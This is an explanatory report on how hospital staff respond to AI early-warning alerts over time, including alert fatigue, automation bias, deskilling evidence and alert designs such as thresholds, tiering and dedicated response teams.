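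These counts don't include the number of suitable patients, so they can't show whether doctors used the tools for a growing or shrinking share of them. If suitable appointments rose from 50 to 200 a day while the share in which doctors used the tool fell from 80% to 50%, daily use would still rise from 40 to 100. The 127 clinicians amount to only two or three per specialty, and because they volunteered, they may have been the most interested ones.

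### Why the results differ

The table lists each system and the step that researchers counted as a response. The alert burdens per person for the Zwolle wards and TREWS are averages calculated from the published totals.

| System and setting | Who responds, and how the system reaches them | Burden | Follow-up | Step counted | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKED, emergency department, Haifa | Doctors, who open it themselves | Doctors choose when to use it | 4 weeks | Using the tool | 68% to 30% |
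| Wearable sensors, internal medicine ward, Zwolle | Nurses, who check trends without alarms | 22 patient-shifts per nurse in total | 6 months | Written report each shift | 76% to 57% to 48% |
| Wearable sensors, surgical ward, Zwolle | Nurses, who check trends without alarms | 62 patient-shifts per nurse in total | 6 months | Written report each shift | 76% to 74% to 71%, possibly chance |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments, San Diego | Nurses, by pop-up | 1.65 alerts per nurse per month | 5 months | Answering the pop-up | Steady, 5.9% unanswered |
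| TREWS, emergency and inpatient units of five hospitals | Doctors and advanced practice providers, by icon | 14 evaluations per clinician in total | 11 to 24 months | Entering an evaluation | 89% on average, no trend reported |
| Ochsner, non-critical wards of 14 hospitals | Nurses and prescribers, by pop-up | Fell during the study | 6 months | Any logged action | 8.7% to 12.2%, hospitals changed |
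| CHARTwatch, general medicine ward, Toronto | Doctors and charge nurse, by phone | 2.6 alerts a day for the whole ward | 19 months | Four sets of vital signs in 24 hours | 65% to 74% |
| Three AI tools, teaching hospital, Hebei | Clinicians, in outpatient and specialist work | No ward alerts | 18 months | Number of uses | No rate reported |

In both clear declines, staff had to remember to look. Doctors could stop using SHAKED by doing nothing, and the software in Zwolle didn't remind nurses who forgot to check the trends. A nurse has to act to dismiss a pop-up, which probably explains much of the contrast between these declines and the steady responses to COMPOSER. This isn't a general rule, since TREWS used only an icon in the patient list and clinicians still evaluated 89% of its alerts. The surgical nurses in Zwolle also kept up their checks without any alarm.

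Some of the contrast comes from what was measured. Use of a tool that doctors have to open drops as soon as they lose interest, but nurses who lose interest in a pop-up may still click an answer, so the acknowledgement rate doesn't change. The mix of answers is a better sign of interest than the share of alerts acknowledged, so it matters that the San Diego nurses' answers stayed consistent too. CHARTwatch's measure is harder to satisfy with a click, because somebody has to take the vital signs.

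The decline in responses tracks the number of alerts only loosely. Surgical nurses in Zwolle received about three times as many alerts as medical nurses, but their responses didn't decline more, which suggests that the number of alerts wasn't the main cause. The users whose responses declined all had a system that seldom gave them a reason to act differently. CHARTwatch's users had more reason to respond, because about 27% of the patients with an alert later died, moved to intensive care or the ward's higher-care unit, or transferred to palliative care. That is well above the 15% at which the nurse in the earlier example stops going to the bedside.

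The low alert burden limits what the favourable results can show about repeated exposure. TREWS clinicians entered an average of 14 evaluations each over up to two years. On the Toronto ward, the alerts were spread evenly over seven medical teams, so each team had about one every three days, and a resident who spent a month with one team would have had about 11. Because the ward trained new residents every month, its doctors' response could have stayed high for 19 months even if each doctor's interest faded after 20 or 30 alerts. The charge nurses are most likely to have seen hundreds of alerts, but the published rate doesn't separate their responses from the doctors'.

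Changes to the systems during follow-up also make the trends harder to interpret. Ochsner's team reviewed the alerts weekly during the pilot and kept improving their wording and layout with staff feedback. Fewer and clearer alerts may well have raised the response, so it's unclear whether staff would have tired of the original version. In March 2022, the Toronto team began silencing a patient's alerts after the fifth one, because a few patients were triggering a very large number. That was the last month of the study, so the change can't explain much of the rise.

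A short study can mistake a return to normal use for a lasting decline, or end before a decline begins. Curiosity about the launch may have raised use in the early weeks of SHAKED, so the later fall may have been a return to an ordinary level. The five months of COMPOSER may have been too short for a decline to begin. Such studies would be easier to compare if they reported the number of alerts per person as well as the time elapsed. An emergency nurse in San Diego could take five months to receive eight alerts, while the charge nurses' phone in Toronto could receive that many in about three days.

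Most of these hospitals also continued their support during the studies. The Toronto committee met weekly at first and then monthly, and the ward trained every new nurse to use CHARTwatch. The TREWS project team tracked units' responses each week. Such support doesn't guarantee a steady response. In Zwolle, the project team presented the compliance figures every month and emailed the results to all the nurses, but compliance on the medical ward still fell.

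## Does lower compliance harm patients, and when is it right to ignore an alert?

Patients do worse when staff leave an AI alert unanswered, but it is much less certain that the lack of response is the cause. Staff choose which alerts to answer, so patients whose alerts go unanswered may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival. Some alerts are also wrong, and acting on them can hurt a patient.

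### Cardiac arrests after unanswered alerts

The most direct evidence from general wards comes from the earlier DeepCARS trial, at Inha University Hospital in Incheon, South Korea. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 35,627 ward admissions in 2023. In 2,906 of them, the patient's score reached 95 out of 100, which triggered an alert. The investigators divided these patients into those who were reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the first alert (48.4%) and the rest, whom they called "usual care".

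| | Response within 24 hours | No response within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, department, season, weekday of admission and early warning score at admission, patients who got a response had a 46% lower risk of cardiac arrest (95% confidence interval 12% to 80%) and a 35% lower risk of death. If the responses caused the whole difference in arrests, staff prevented about one arrest for every 100 patients they attended to.

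How quickly and consistently staff responded also seemed to matter. Arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours. When staff answered more than 90% of a patient's alerts, arrest or death was between a quarter and half as common as when they answered fewer than 50%.

But the way the investigators formed the groups would make responding look beneficial even if it did no good. A patient who arrests two hours after the alert, before anyone has responded, presumably counts as usual care, even if a nurse was already on the way. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient has to survive until the response to join the group that got one.

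A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can be. Of 2,000 alerted patients, 40 will arrest whatever staff do, 20 of them in the first 24 hours. Staff plan to see half of the patients, at times spread evenly over those 24 hours. The early and late arrests both split evenly between patients staff plan to see and the rest. But five of the ten early arrests in the planned group happen before staff arrive, so those patients are counted as having had no response. That gives 15 arrests among patients who got a response and 25 among the others, or 1.5% against 2.5%. A useless response would therefore appear to cut the risk by 39%, not far from the 46% at Inha.

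The real bias may be smaller, since staff may have come quickly when they came at all. But if staff were on their way to just eight of the 31 patients who arrested without a response, moving those eight to the response group would remove the difference, leaving 23 arrests in each group. The trial's survival curves don't resolve this, because they start at the alert for patients without a response but at the response for the others. The curves therefore include the first hours after the alert, probably the most dangerous, only for patients without a response.

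The groups also differed in when help was available. The hospital's rapid response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on non-holiday weekdays, at most 55 of the week's 168 hours. The investigators acknowledge that many usual-care patients came in outside those hours, when the hospital had fewer staff. Adjusting for the weekday of admission doesn't account for the hour of the alert. Usual-care patients were also two years older on average and had worse scores at admission, and the investigators couldn't obtain data on patients' other illnesses. At the moment of the alert, however, the patients who got a response had slightly worse early warning scores.

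The investigators addressed such doubts with sensitivity analyses. The risk ratio for cardiac arrest was 0.54 in the main analysis, 0.51 without adjustment, 0.51 when they paired each patient who got a response with a similar one who didn't, and 0.54 when they left out patients who had returned from intensive care. They also calculated an E-value of 3.11, meaning that an unmeasured factor would need a risk ratio of 3.11 with both response and arrest to explain the result away. A factor that strong is hard to imagine, but risk ratios of 1.54 would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect, and being on a thinly staffed ward at night could plausibly be linked that strongly to both. None of these analyses deals with the timing problem, since they all keep the same two groups.

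The investigators registered the trial in November 2024, more than ten months after it ended, so readers can't confirm from the public record that they chose the outcomes and the grouping in advance. They report that they followed a prespecified plan and that independent statisticians who didn't know the groups analysed the outcomes. Some of the article's authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

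The findings on delay and persistence are weaker still. Only 15 patients who got a response had an arrest, so comparing response times in bands of a few hours involves a handful of people. A response after 22 hours may also have been prompted by the patient visibly getting worse. On persistence, the sickest patients have the most chances to fall below 90% compliance because they trigger the most alerts. A patient with a single answered alert has a compliance of 100%, while one who worsens over a week and triggers 20 alerts needs 19 answers to exceed 90%.

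### Evidence from sepsis alerts

Adams and colleagues studied deaths after TREWS alerts at five hospitals in 2022. They followed patients forward in time, but again compared them by what clinicians did. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, so mortality was roughly 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it, a difference of one death for every 30 patients.

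Timing should distort this comparison less than the one at Inha, because few patients die within three hours of an alert. But nobody assigned responses at random, so the groups may still differ in other ways, as the review notes. Clinicians may have confirmed an alert late because their team was overwhelmed and slow with everything else, or because the patient's sepsis was hard to recognise. The analysis also covers only patients who had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians confirmed 38% of evaluated TREWS alerts, so the result applies to the minority of alerts that were true and can't show the harm or benefit of setting aside the others.

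A third kind of evidence compares hospitals or periods with an alert system to those without one. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19% lower with a system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Patients were also 52% more likely to get antibiotics on time.

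This avoids sorting patients by the response they got, but 21 of the 22 studies were observational, and many compared one year with another. Several selected patients by a diagnosis of sepsis. An alert prompts doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if it saves nobody. The link between response and survival is loose, too. Timely antibiotics rose by 24% with electronic alerts and by 130% with manual ones, such as an announcement in the department, yet only the electronic alerts had a clear association with fewer deaths. (The intervals overlap widely, so this may be chance.)

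Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alerts in emergency departments, found that only three of 11 studies looked at the effects on real care. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that automated sepsis alerts lowered mortality, more so in emergency departments and general wards than in intensive care.

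Together, these studies make it likely that answering true alerts helps some patients. They don't quantify the harm to patients when compliance drops from, say, 80% to 60%. That harm depends on which alerts staff stop answering, and it may be very small if they stop answering the least believable ones first.

### Alerts that add little

An alert can be correct and still be useless because it arrives after the staff have noticed the problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the sepsis model made by Epic, the records company. It reportedly identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time, but only 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent foresight came from the tests and treatments that worried doctors had already ordered. A doctor who dismisses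 such an alert because she has just prescribed the antibiotics loses nothing. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. (Epic points to studies in which its model improved outcomes, and has released a second version that it says performs better.)

Answering every alert also takes staff away from other patients. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. His estimate of half is an impression rather than a count, and it would be far lower than the St. Louis ward model's rate of eight false alerts in nine.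 Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems.

Hospitals sometimes come to share their nurses' doubts about an alert system. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said that its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics and often led nowhere, and that nurses were quicker to spot the patients who were really sick. The hospital decided against adopting the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. During the trial, a nurse who had learned to give those alerts little weight would have looked non-compliant even though that judgment was right.

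### Pressure to obey

Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared, and the charge nurse told him to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so giving her fluid quickly could have overloaded her circulation and caused fluid to build up in her lungs. He objected, and when the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

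This is Hart's own account, given to Scientific American. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgement. The alert may have been correct, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis and the account leaves open whether she had it. The treatment attached to the alert would have harmed her. An alert is meant to get somebody to look at the patient, and Hart did, but an audit that counted fluids given after sepsis alerts would record a failure.

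Beebe told *The Wall Street Journal* about a similar conflict on an oncology ward, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. She was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any flagged patient, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it. That safeguard is reasonable in principle, but on a busy night it makes following the alert the quickest option for the nurse, even when a false alert means unnecessary tests for the patient.

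These stories show that the pressure exists, but not how common it is. They are also less independent than they look, because Beebe represents the California Nurses Association at her hospital and appears in the magazine of National Nurses United, a union that complains of time lost to false early-warning alarms. Nurses who gave in to a wrong alert, or mistakenly overrode a correct one, are unlikely to volunteer the story to a reporter.

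### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a system's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Clinicians can do this without a charge nurse ordering them to. One reason may be that agreeing with the AI feels safer, because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, suggested this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

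*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 223 health professionals diagnosed simulated cases. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless fewer than one in ten got the cases right unaided. If it does, someone with a 50% chance of being right alone would have a 91% chance with correct advice. The professionals were therefore using the advice, even when it was wrong.

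According to the review, junior staff and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when the advice was hard to check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. A sepsis alert on a ward at night combines several of these conditions, because the staff are often junior and the blood tests that could contradict the alert take time. The randomised simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found a sign of overreliance among physicians on suggestions an AI made while they were still questioning the patient.

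Simulated cases probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, since participants can't walk over and look at the patient as Hart did, but they may also understate it because participants don't have 11 other patients waiting.

### Performance without the AI

Staff who rely on an alert system may also lose skills, and so work less well when it gives no alert or is switched off. This matters on wards because models miss some patients. The St. Louis model missed three in ten patients with sepsis, who depended on staff noticing their condition without an alert.

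The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

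| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors read mammograms less well when they expected AI support.

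Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that he doubted doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that workload might explain the fall instead, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the doctors may not have been much busier overall, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for the diagnostic examinations that the study counted. The centres filled that capacity from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which could explain some of the fall.

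The bottom row of the table supports this suspicion. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight points. In this study, doctors using AI found slightly less than before it arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients had changed. The study also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, so the harm to patients may have been small.

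van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, propose that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the examination, which becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the basic vigilance that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* names it as the only direct evidence of deskilling that its search found.

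A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between their rates before and after the AI period disappeared after adjustment.

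Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss might fade once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small growths, which would fit their steady count of advanced adenomas. If so, the Norwegian trial could not have detected the same change.

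Both studies took place in settings very different from a ward. Polyp detection runs throughout the inspection, so a doctor can come to depend on it within weeks, while the emergency nurses in San Diego seldom saw a COMPOSER alert. Ward staff would more likely show dependence by taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, which neither study tested. Measuring this dependence would require a comparison with staff who had never had the alert, as in Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

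### What to aim for

Alert fatigue makes staff miss true alerts, and automation bias makes them act on false ones. A ward with both problems could have the same compliance as a ward with neither. The invented wards below each get 100 alerts, 20 of them true. As in the earlier example of the nurse who learns from false alarms, reaching a deteriorating patient adds 100 units and every response subtracts 15.

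| Ward | Acts on true alerts | Acts on false alerts | Compliance | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 40% | 1,800 − 600 = 1,200 |
| B | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 40% | 800 − 600 = 200 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 |

Wards A and B have the same compliance, but A's patients gain six times as much. Ward A also does better than ward C, where staff obey every alert, even though A's staff miss two true ones. Raising A's compliance towards C's would make things worse. A sensible target is therefore a high rate of action on true alerts and a low rate on false ones.

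Whether an alert is worth acting on depends on the action. A quick look at the patient takes so little time that it can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. Staff can't always tell a false alert from a true one without looking, so a hospital has good reason to expect them to check the patient after nearly every alert, if there aren't too many. Fluids and antibiotics are different because they can harm patients who don't need them. A hospital should expect staff to refuse these treatments fairly often, and a nurse like Hart shouldn't need a passing doctor to back him up.

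By this standard, nobody can say whether the 48.4% at Inha was too low. Of the 1,497 patients without a response, 1,466 had no cardiac arrest on the ward, but some needed intensive care, and others may already have been on the right treatment. A blinded review of a random sample of those records could estimate how many patients had needed someone to see them that day.

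## Which alert designs keep clinicians responding?

Sending alerts to nurses whose main job is to answer them has the best record of a lasting response among the changes hospitals have made. At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, these nurses have consistently followed the protocol for over 90% of alerts. Studies of other changes, such as raising alert thresholds and silencing repeat alerts, have mostly measured accuracy, the number of alerts or patient outcomes. Their results give good reason to expect clinicians to respond better, but few of the studies tracked responses long enough to see whether any improvement lasted.

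### A better model or a higher threshold

A hospital can reduce false alerts by switching to a more accurate model or by raising its current model's alert threshold. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues) compared six scores on past records from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system in the United States. In 16,693 of the 362,926 stays, the patient died on a general ward or was transferred from one to intensive care.

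The table covers three of the scores at two thresholds each. NEWS adds up points for vital signs, eCART is a machine-learning model, and the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) is the AI score available in Epic's record system.

| Score and threshold | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Deteriorations missed | Stays flagged per deterioration caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 (84%) | 2,638 | 8.2 |
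| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 | 11,238 (67%) | 5,455 | 4.6 |
| eCART, 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 (84%) | 2,704 | 5.3 |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 | 12,711 (76%) | 3,982 | 3.7 |
| EDI, 41 | 121,471 | 13,685 (82%) | 3,008 | 8.9 |
| EDI, 54 | 37,996 | 8,967 (54%) | 7,726 | 4.2 |

Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 cuts the number of flagged stays by 55% but doubles the number of missed patients. Switching from NEWS at 5 to eCART at 94 cuts flagged stays by 36% and misses only 66 more patients. Switching to a better model therefore adds far fewer missed patients than raising the threshold, although NEWS is free and eCART is a commercial product. Using AI doesn't guarantee an improvement, since EDI at 41 flags more patients than NEWS at 5 and also misses more.

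When eCART was at 94 or above, the patient deteriorated within 24 hours 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for NEWS at 5 or above. This difference could affect whether clinicians keep responding. The nurse in the earlier example, with her 15% threshold, would keep answering eCART alerts but eventually stop answering NEWS alerts.

Whether to raise eCART's alert threshold further, from 94 to 97, depends on how much effort each check takes. About 27,000 hospital stays reached a score of 94 but never 97, and 4.7% of those patients deteriorated. Answering these alerts would be worthwhile if a check took 4 units of effort, but not if it took 15.

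Staff can also reach more deteriorating patients with a stricter threshold than with a looser one if they respond to its alerts more often. Raising the eCART threshold from 94 to 97 misses 9% of the deteriorations caught at 94, so staff would have to raise their response rate to true alerts by a tenth, for example from 70% to 77%, to make up for the loss. For NEWS, they would have to raise it by a quarter, for example from 60% to 75%. Edelson and colleagues had no response data to test this, and two of them hold a patent on eCART. At Ochsner, the response rose while alert numbers fell, but hospitals were joining at the same time.

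Different data may also improve a score. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning score that uses what nurses enter in the record. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others. These mortality figures don't measure how often staff acted on the score or whether they kept doing so.

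### Silencing repeats and unreliable periods

A model that recalculates a patient's risk several times an hour can repeat the same alert all day. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a deterioration model that updates every 20 minutes, pages staff if the risk is above the threshold, and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. For a patient who stays above the threshold for 24 hours, the pause reduces pages from 72 to four.

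A patient may get worse while alerts are paused. Under DeepCARS's calendar-day rule, an alert at 1 a.m. silences further alerts for 23 hours, but one at 11 p.m. silences them for only an hour. A fixed pause like Duke's avoids this variation, and an exception for a sharply rising score would make it safer.

Other rules remove alerts that staff have no reason to answer. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) lists the rules used by RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. The group's software withholds an alert if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

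A hospital can also silence a model during periods when it is known to be inaccurate. Clinicians in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland, noticed that BEACON, an AI model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, raised frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, checked this observation with MedLog, a protocol that records every use of a model, including its inputs, its output and, where possible, what happened next.

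Over 114 days and 212 patients, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure (16.4%) as for those who stayed stable (17.4%), so early alarms were almost useless for predicting who would deteriorate. The unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors. Doctors probably missed little as a result, because they already pay close attention to patients who have just arrived.

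This is good evidence that the silenced alarms were uninformative. The unit would need to compare doctors' responses before and after the change, over a longer period than the pilot, to find out whether they took the remaining alarms more seriously. Doctors seem to have acted on some alarms. They ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods, though they may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

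The logs also showed that the lack of a BEACON alert can be falsely reassuring when laboratory results are old. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the predicted risk averaged 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to associate less frequent testing with lower risk, because doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. On a general ward, where blood tests are less frequent, a low score could easily reflect old data, so the display should show how old the data are.

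### Tiers of urgency

Tiered alerts interrupt clinicians only for the most urgent patients and show the rest on a passive display. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the New Jersey group first adjusted the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) because it was too sensitive, then set three tiers: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. Only a red score sends a notification to the rapid response team's phones.

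Red alerts should get a better response because they are more often true and can look and sound different from routine notifications. That difference helped people notice security warnings in the picture-sorting experiment. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* that a tiered system with a filter based on medical knowledge reduced the alert burden when predicting deaths among emergency patients. A lower burden should help, but it isn't a measure of response.

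The drawback of tiering is that some patients deteriorate without ever reaching the red tier. In the Yale New Haven records, 28% of deteriorating patients reached an EDI score of 41 but never 54, so they would have stayed in the yellow tier in New Jersey. Edelson and colleagues found that a threshold of 65 caught only 30% of deteriorations. A red tier starting at 60 would therefore have caught between 30% and 54% of them, although RWJBarnabas's adjusted version may do better.

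Staff notice patients with yellow scores only by looking at a screen. Nurses kept up such checks on only one of the two wards in Zwolle, though clinicians did respond to most TREWS icons. RWJBarnabas is now working on identifying patients whose scores are rising quickly before they reach red, which would alert staff to some yellow patients without interrupting them about every one.

### Alerting only for high-risk patients

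Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, argues that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. The article summarises a Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, first released as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits*. The researchers compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model predicted death within 24 hours, using about two million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Unlike NEWS, the model also used laboratory results and medical history.

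The researchers compared the scores by net benefit, which is the number of deaths correctly predicted minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on the risk at which staff would want to act. If that risk is 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one correct prediction.

By this measure, the model made at most 1.9 more correct predictions per 10,000 patients than NEWS. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

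The headline's "only" is too strong, because there are so many low-risk patients. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are high-risk. The model would gain about 1.6 correct predictions among those 200 and 0.9 among the 9,800 low-risk patients, so about a third of the benefit would come from the low-risk group. These figures also measure the improvement over NEWS, not over having no score.

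Alerting only for patients with a NEWS of 7 or more would reduce the alert burden, since 14% of stays in the Yale New Haven records reached that level. But a third of the patients who deteriorated never reached it, so the AI alert would miss them. It would also often alert staff to patients whose high score had already worried them. The model might be more useful for helping a rapid response team decide which of several high-scoring patients to see first. The Danish study used past records, so it can't show whether staff would respond better to targeted alerts.

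### Sending alerts to a dedicated team

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. During a pilot at two hospitals that began in 2013, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* describes how Kaiser, when it extended the system to 19 more hospitals, removed the scores from the dashboards and sent alerts to a remote nurse instead of directly to the hospital.

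In the system described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020), software recalculates each patient's risk score every hour and alerts a remote nurse when the risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. The nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that the hospital has followed the protocol.

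An 8% risk is too low to justify alerting the nurse in the earlier example, who would have to leave her other patients to respond. A low threshold makes more sense for a remote nurse, who can read a chart with less effort and without taking anyone away from a bedside. Even so, the model detects only 49% of deteriorations, and ward staff have to notice the rest.

The 19 hospitals started using the system one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals that didn't have the system yet. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients with the system and 20.4% of those without it had died. After adjustment for illness and for changes over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients who triggered no alert did no worse, so the team's attention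 to the others doesn't seem to have harmed them.

This comparison avoids the timing problem in the DeepCARS trial at Inha because it groups patients by hospital and date, not by whether someone responded to an alert. It is less clear how the system saved lives. Escobar found no clinically significant change in vital-sign checks or treatments and couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Only the first three hospitals started using the system in random order.

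The evidence on response over time comes from *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by AHRQ, the US government's health care quality agency. It reports that rapid response nurses' compliance is "consistently" above 90%. To comply, a nurse has three hours after the alert to record her assessment and actions using a standard phrase. The compliance rate therefore measures paperwork as well as care, and "consistently" above 90% would still be true if compliance had fallen from 98% to 91%.

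These nurses have seen many more alerts than most of the clinicians in other studies. Kaiser Permanente reports more than 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day. Each hospital has 4.2 full-time rapid response posts, enough to keep one nurse on duty day and night, so each full-time nurse could receive about 180 alerts a year. That is nine times as many as an emergency nurse in San Diego. But Kaiser has monitored the nurses throughout. It ranks its hospitals on the programme's goals, and it praises the nurses at its Antioch hospital for coming first six years in a row.

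The posts are also the main cost. The 21 hospitals need 88 rapid response nurses, or 4.2 each, in addition to the remote team they share. Escobar warns that many hospitals may be unable to afford such an arrangement. It also doesn't satisfy everyone who works in it. Elven Mitchell, the rapid response nurse in Modesto who thought half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, was probably describing this programme.

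At RWJBarnabas, the software notifies the rapid response team directly, without a remote nurse. The committee that planned the system preferred to alert this team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, which covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

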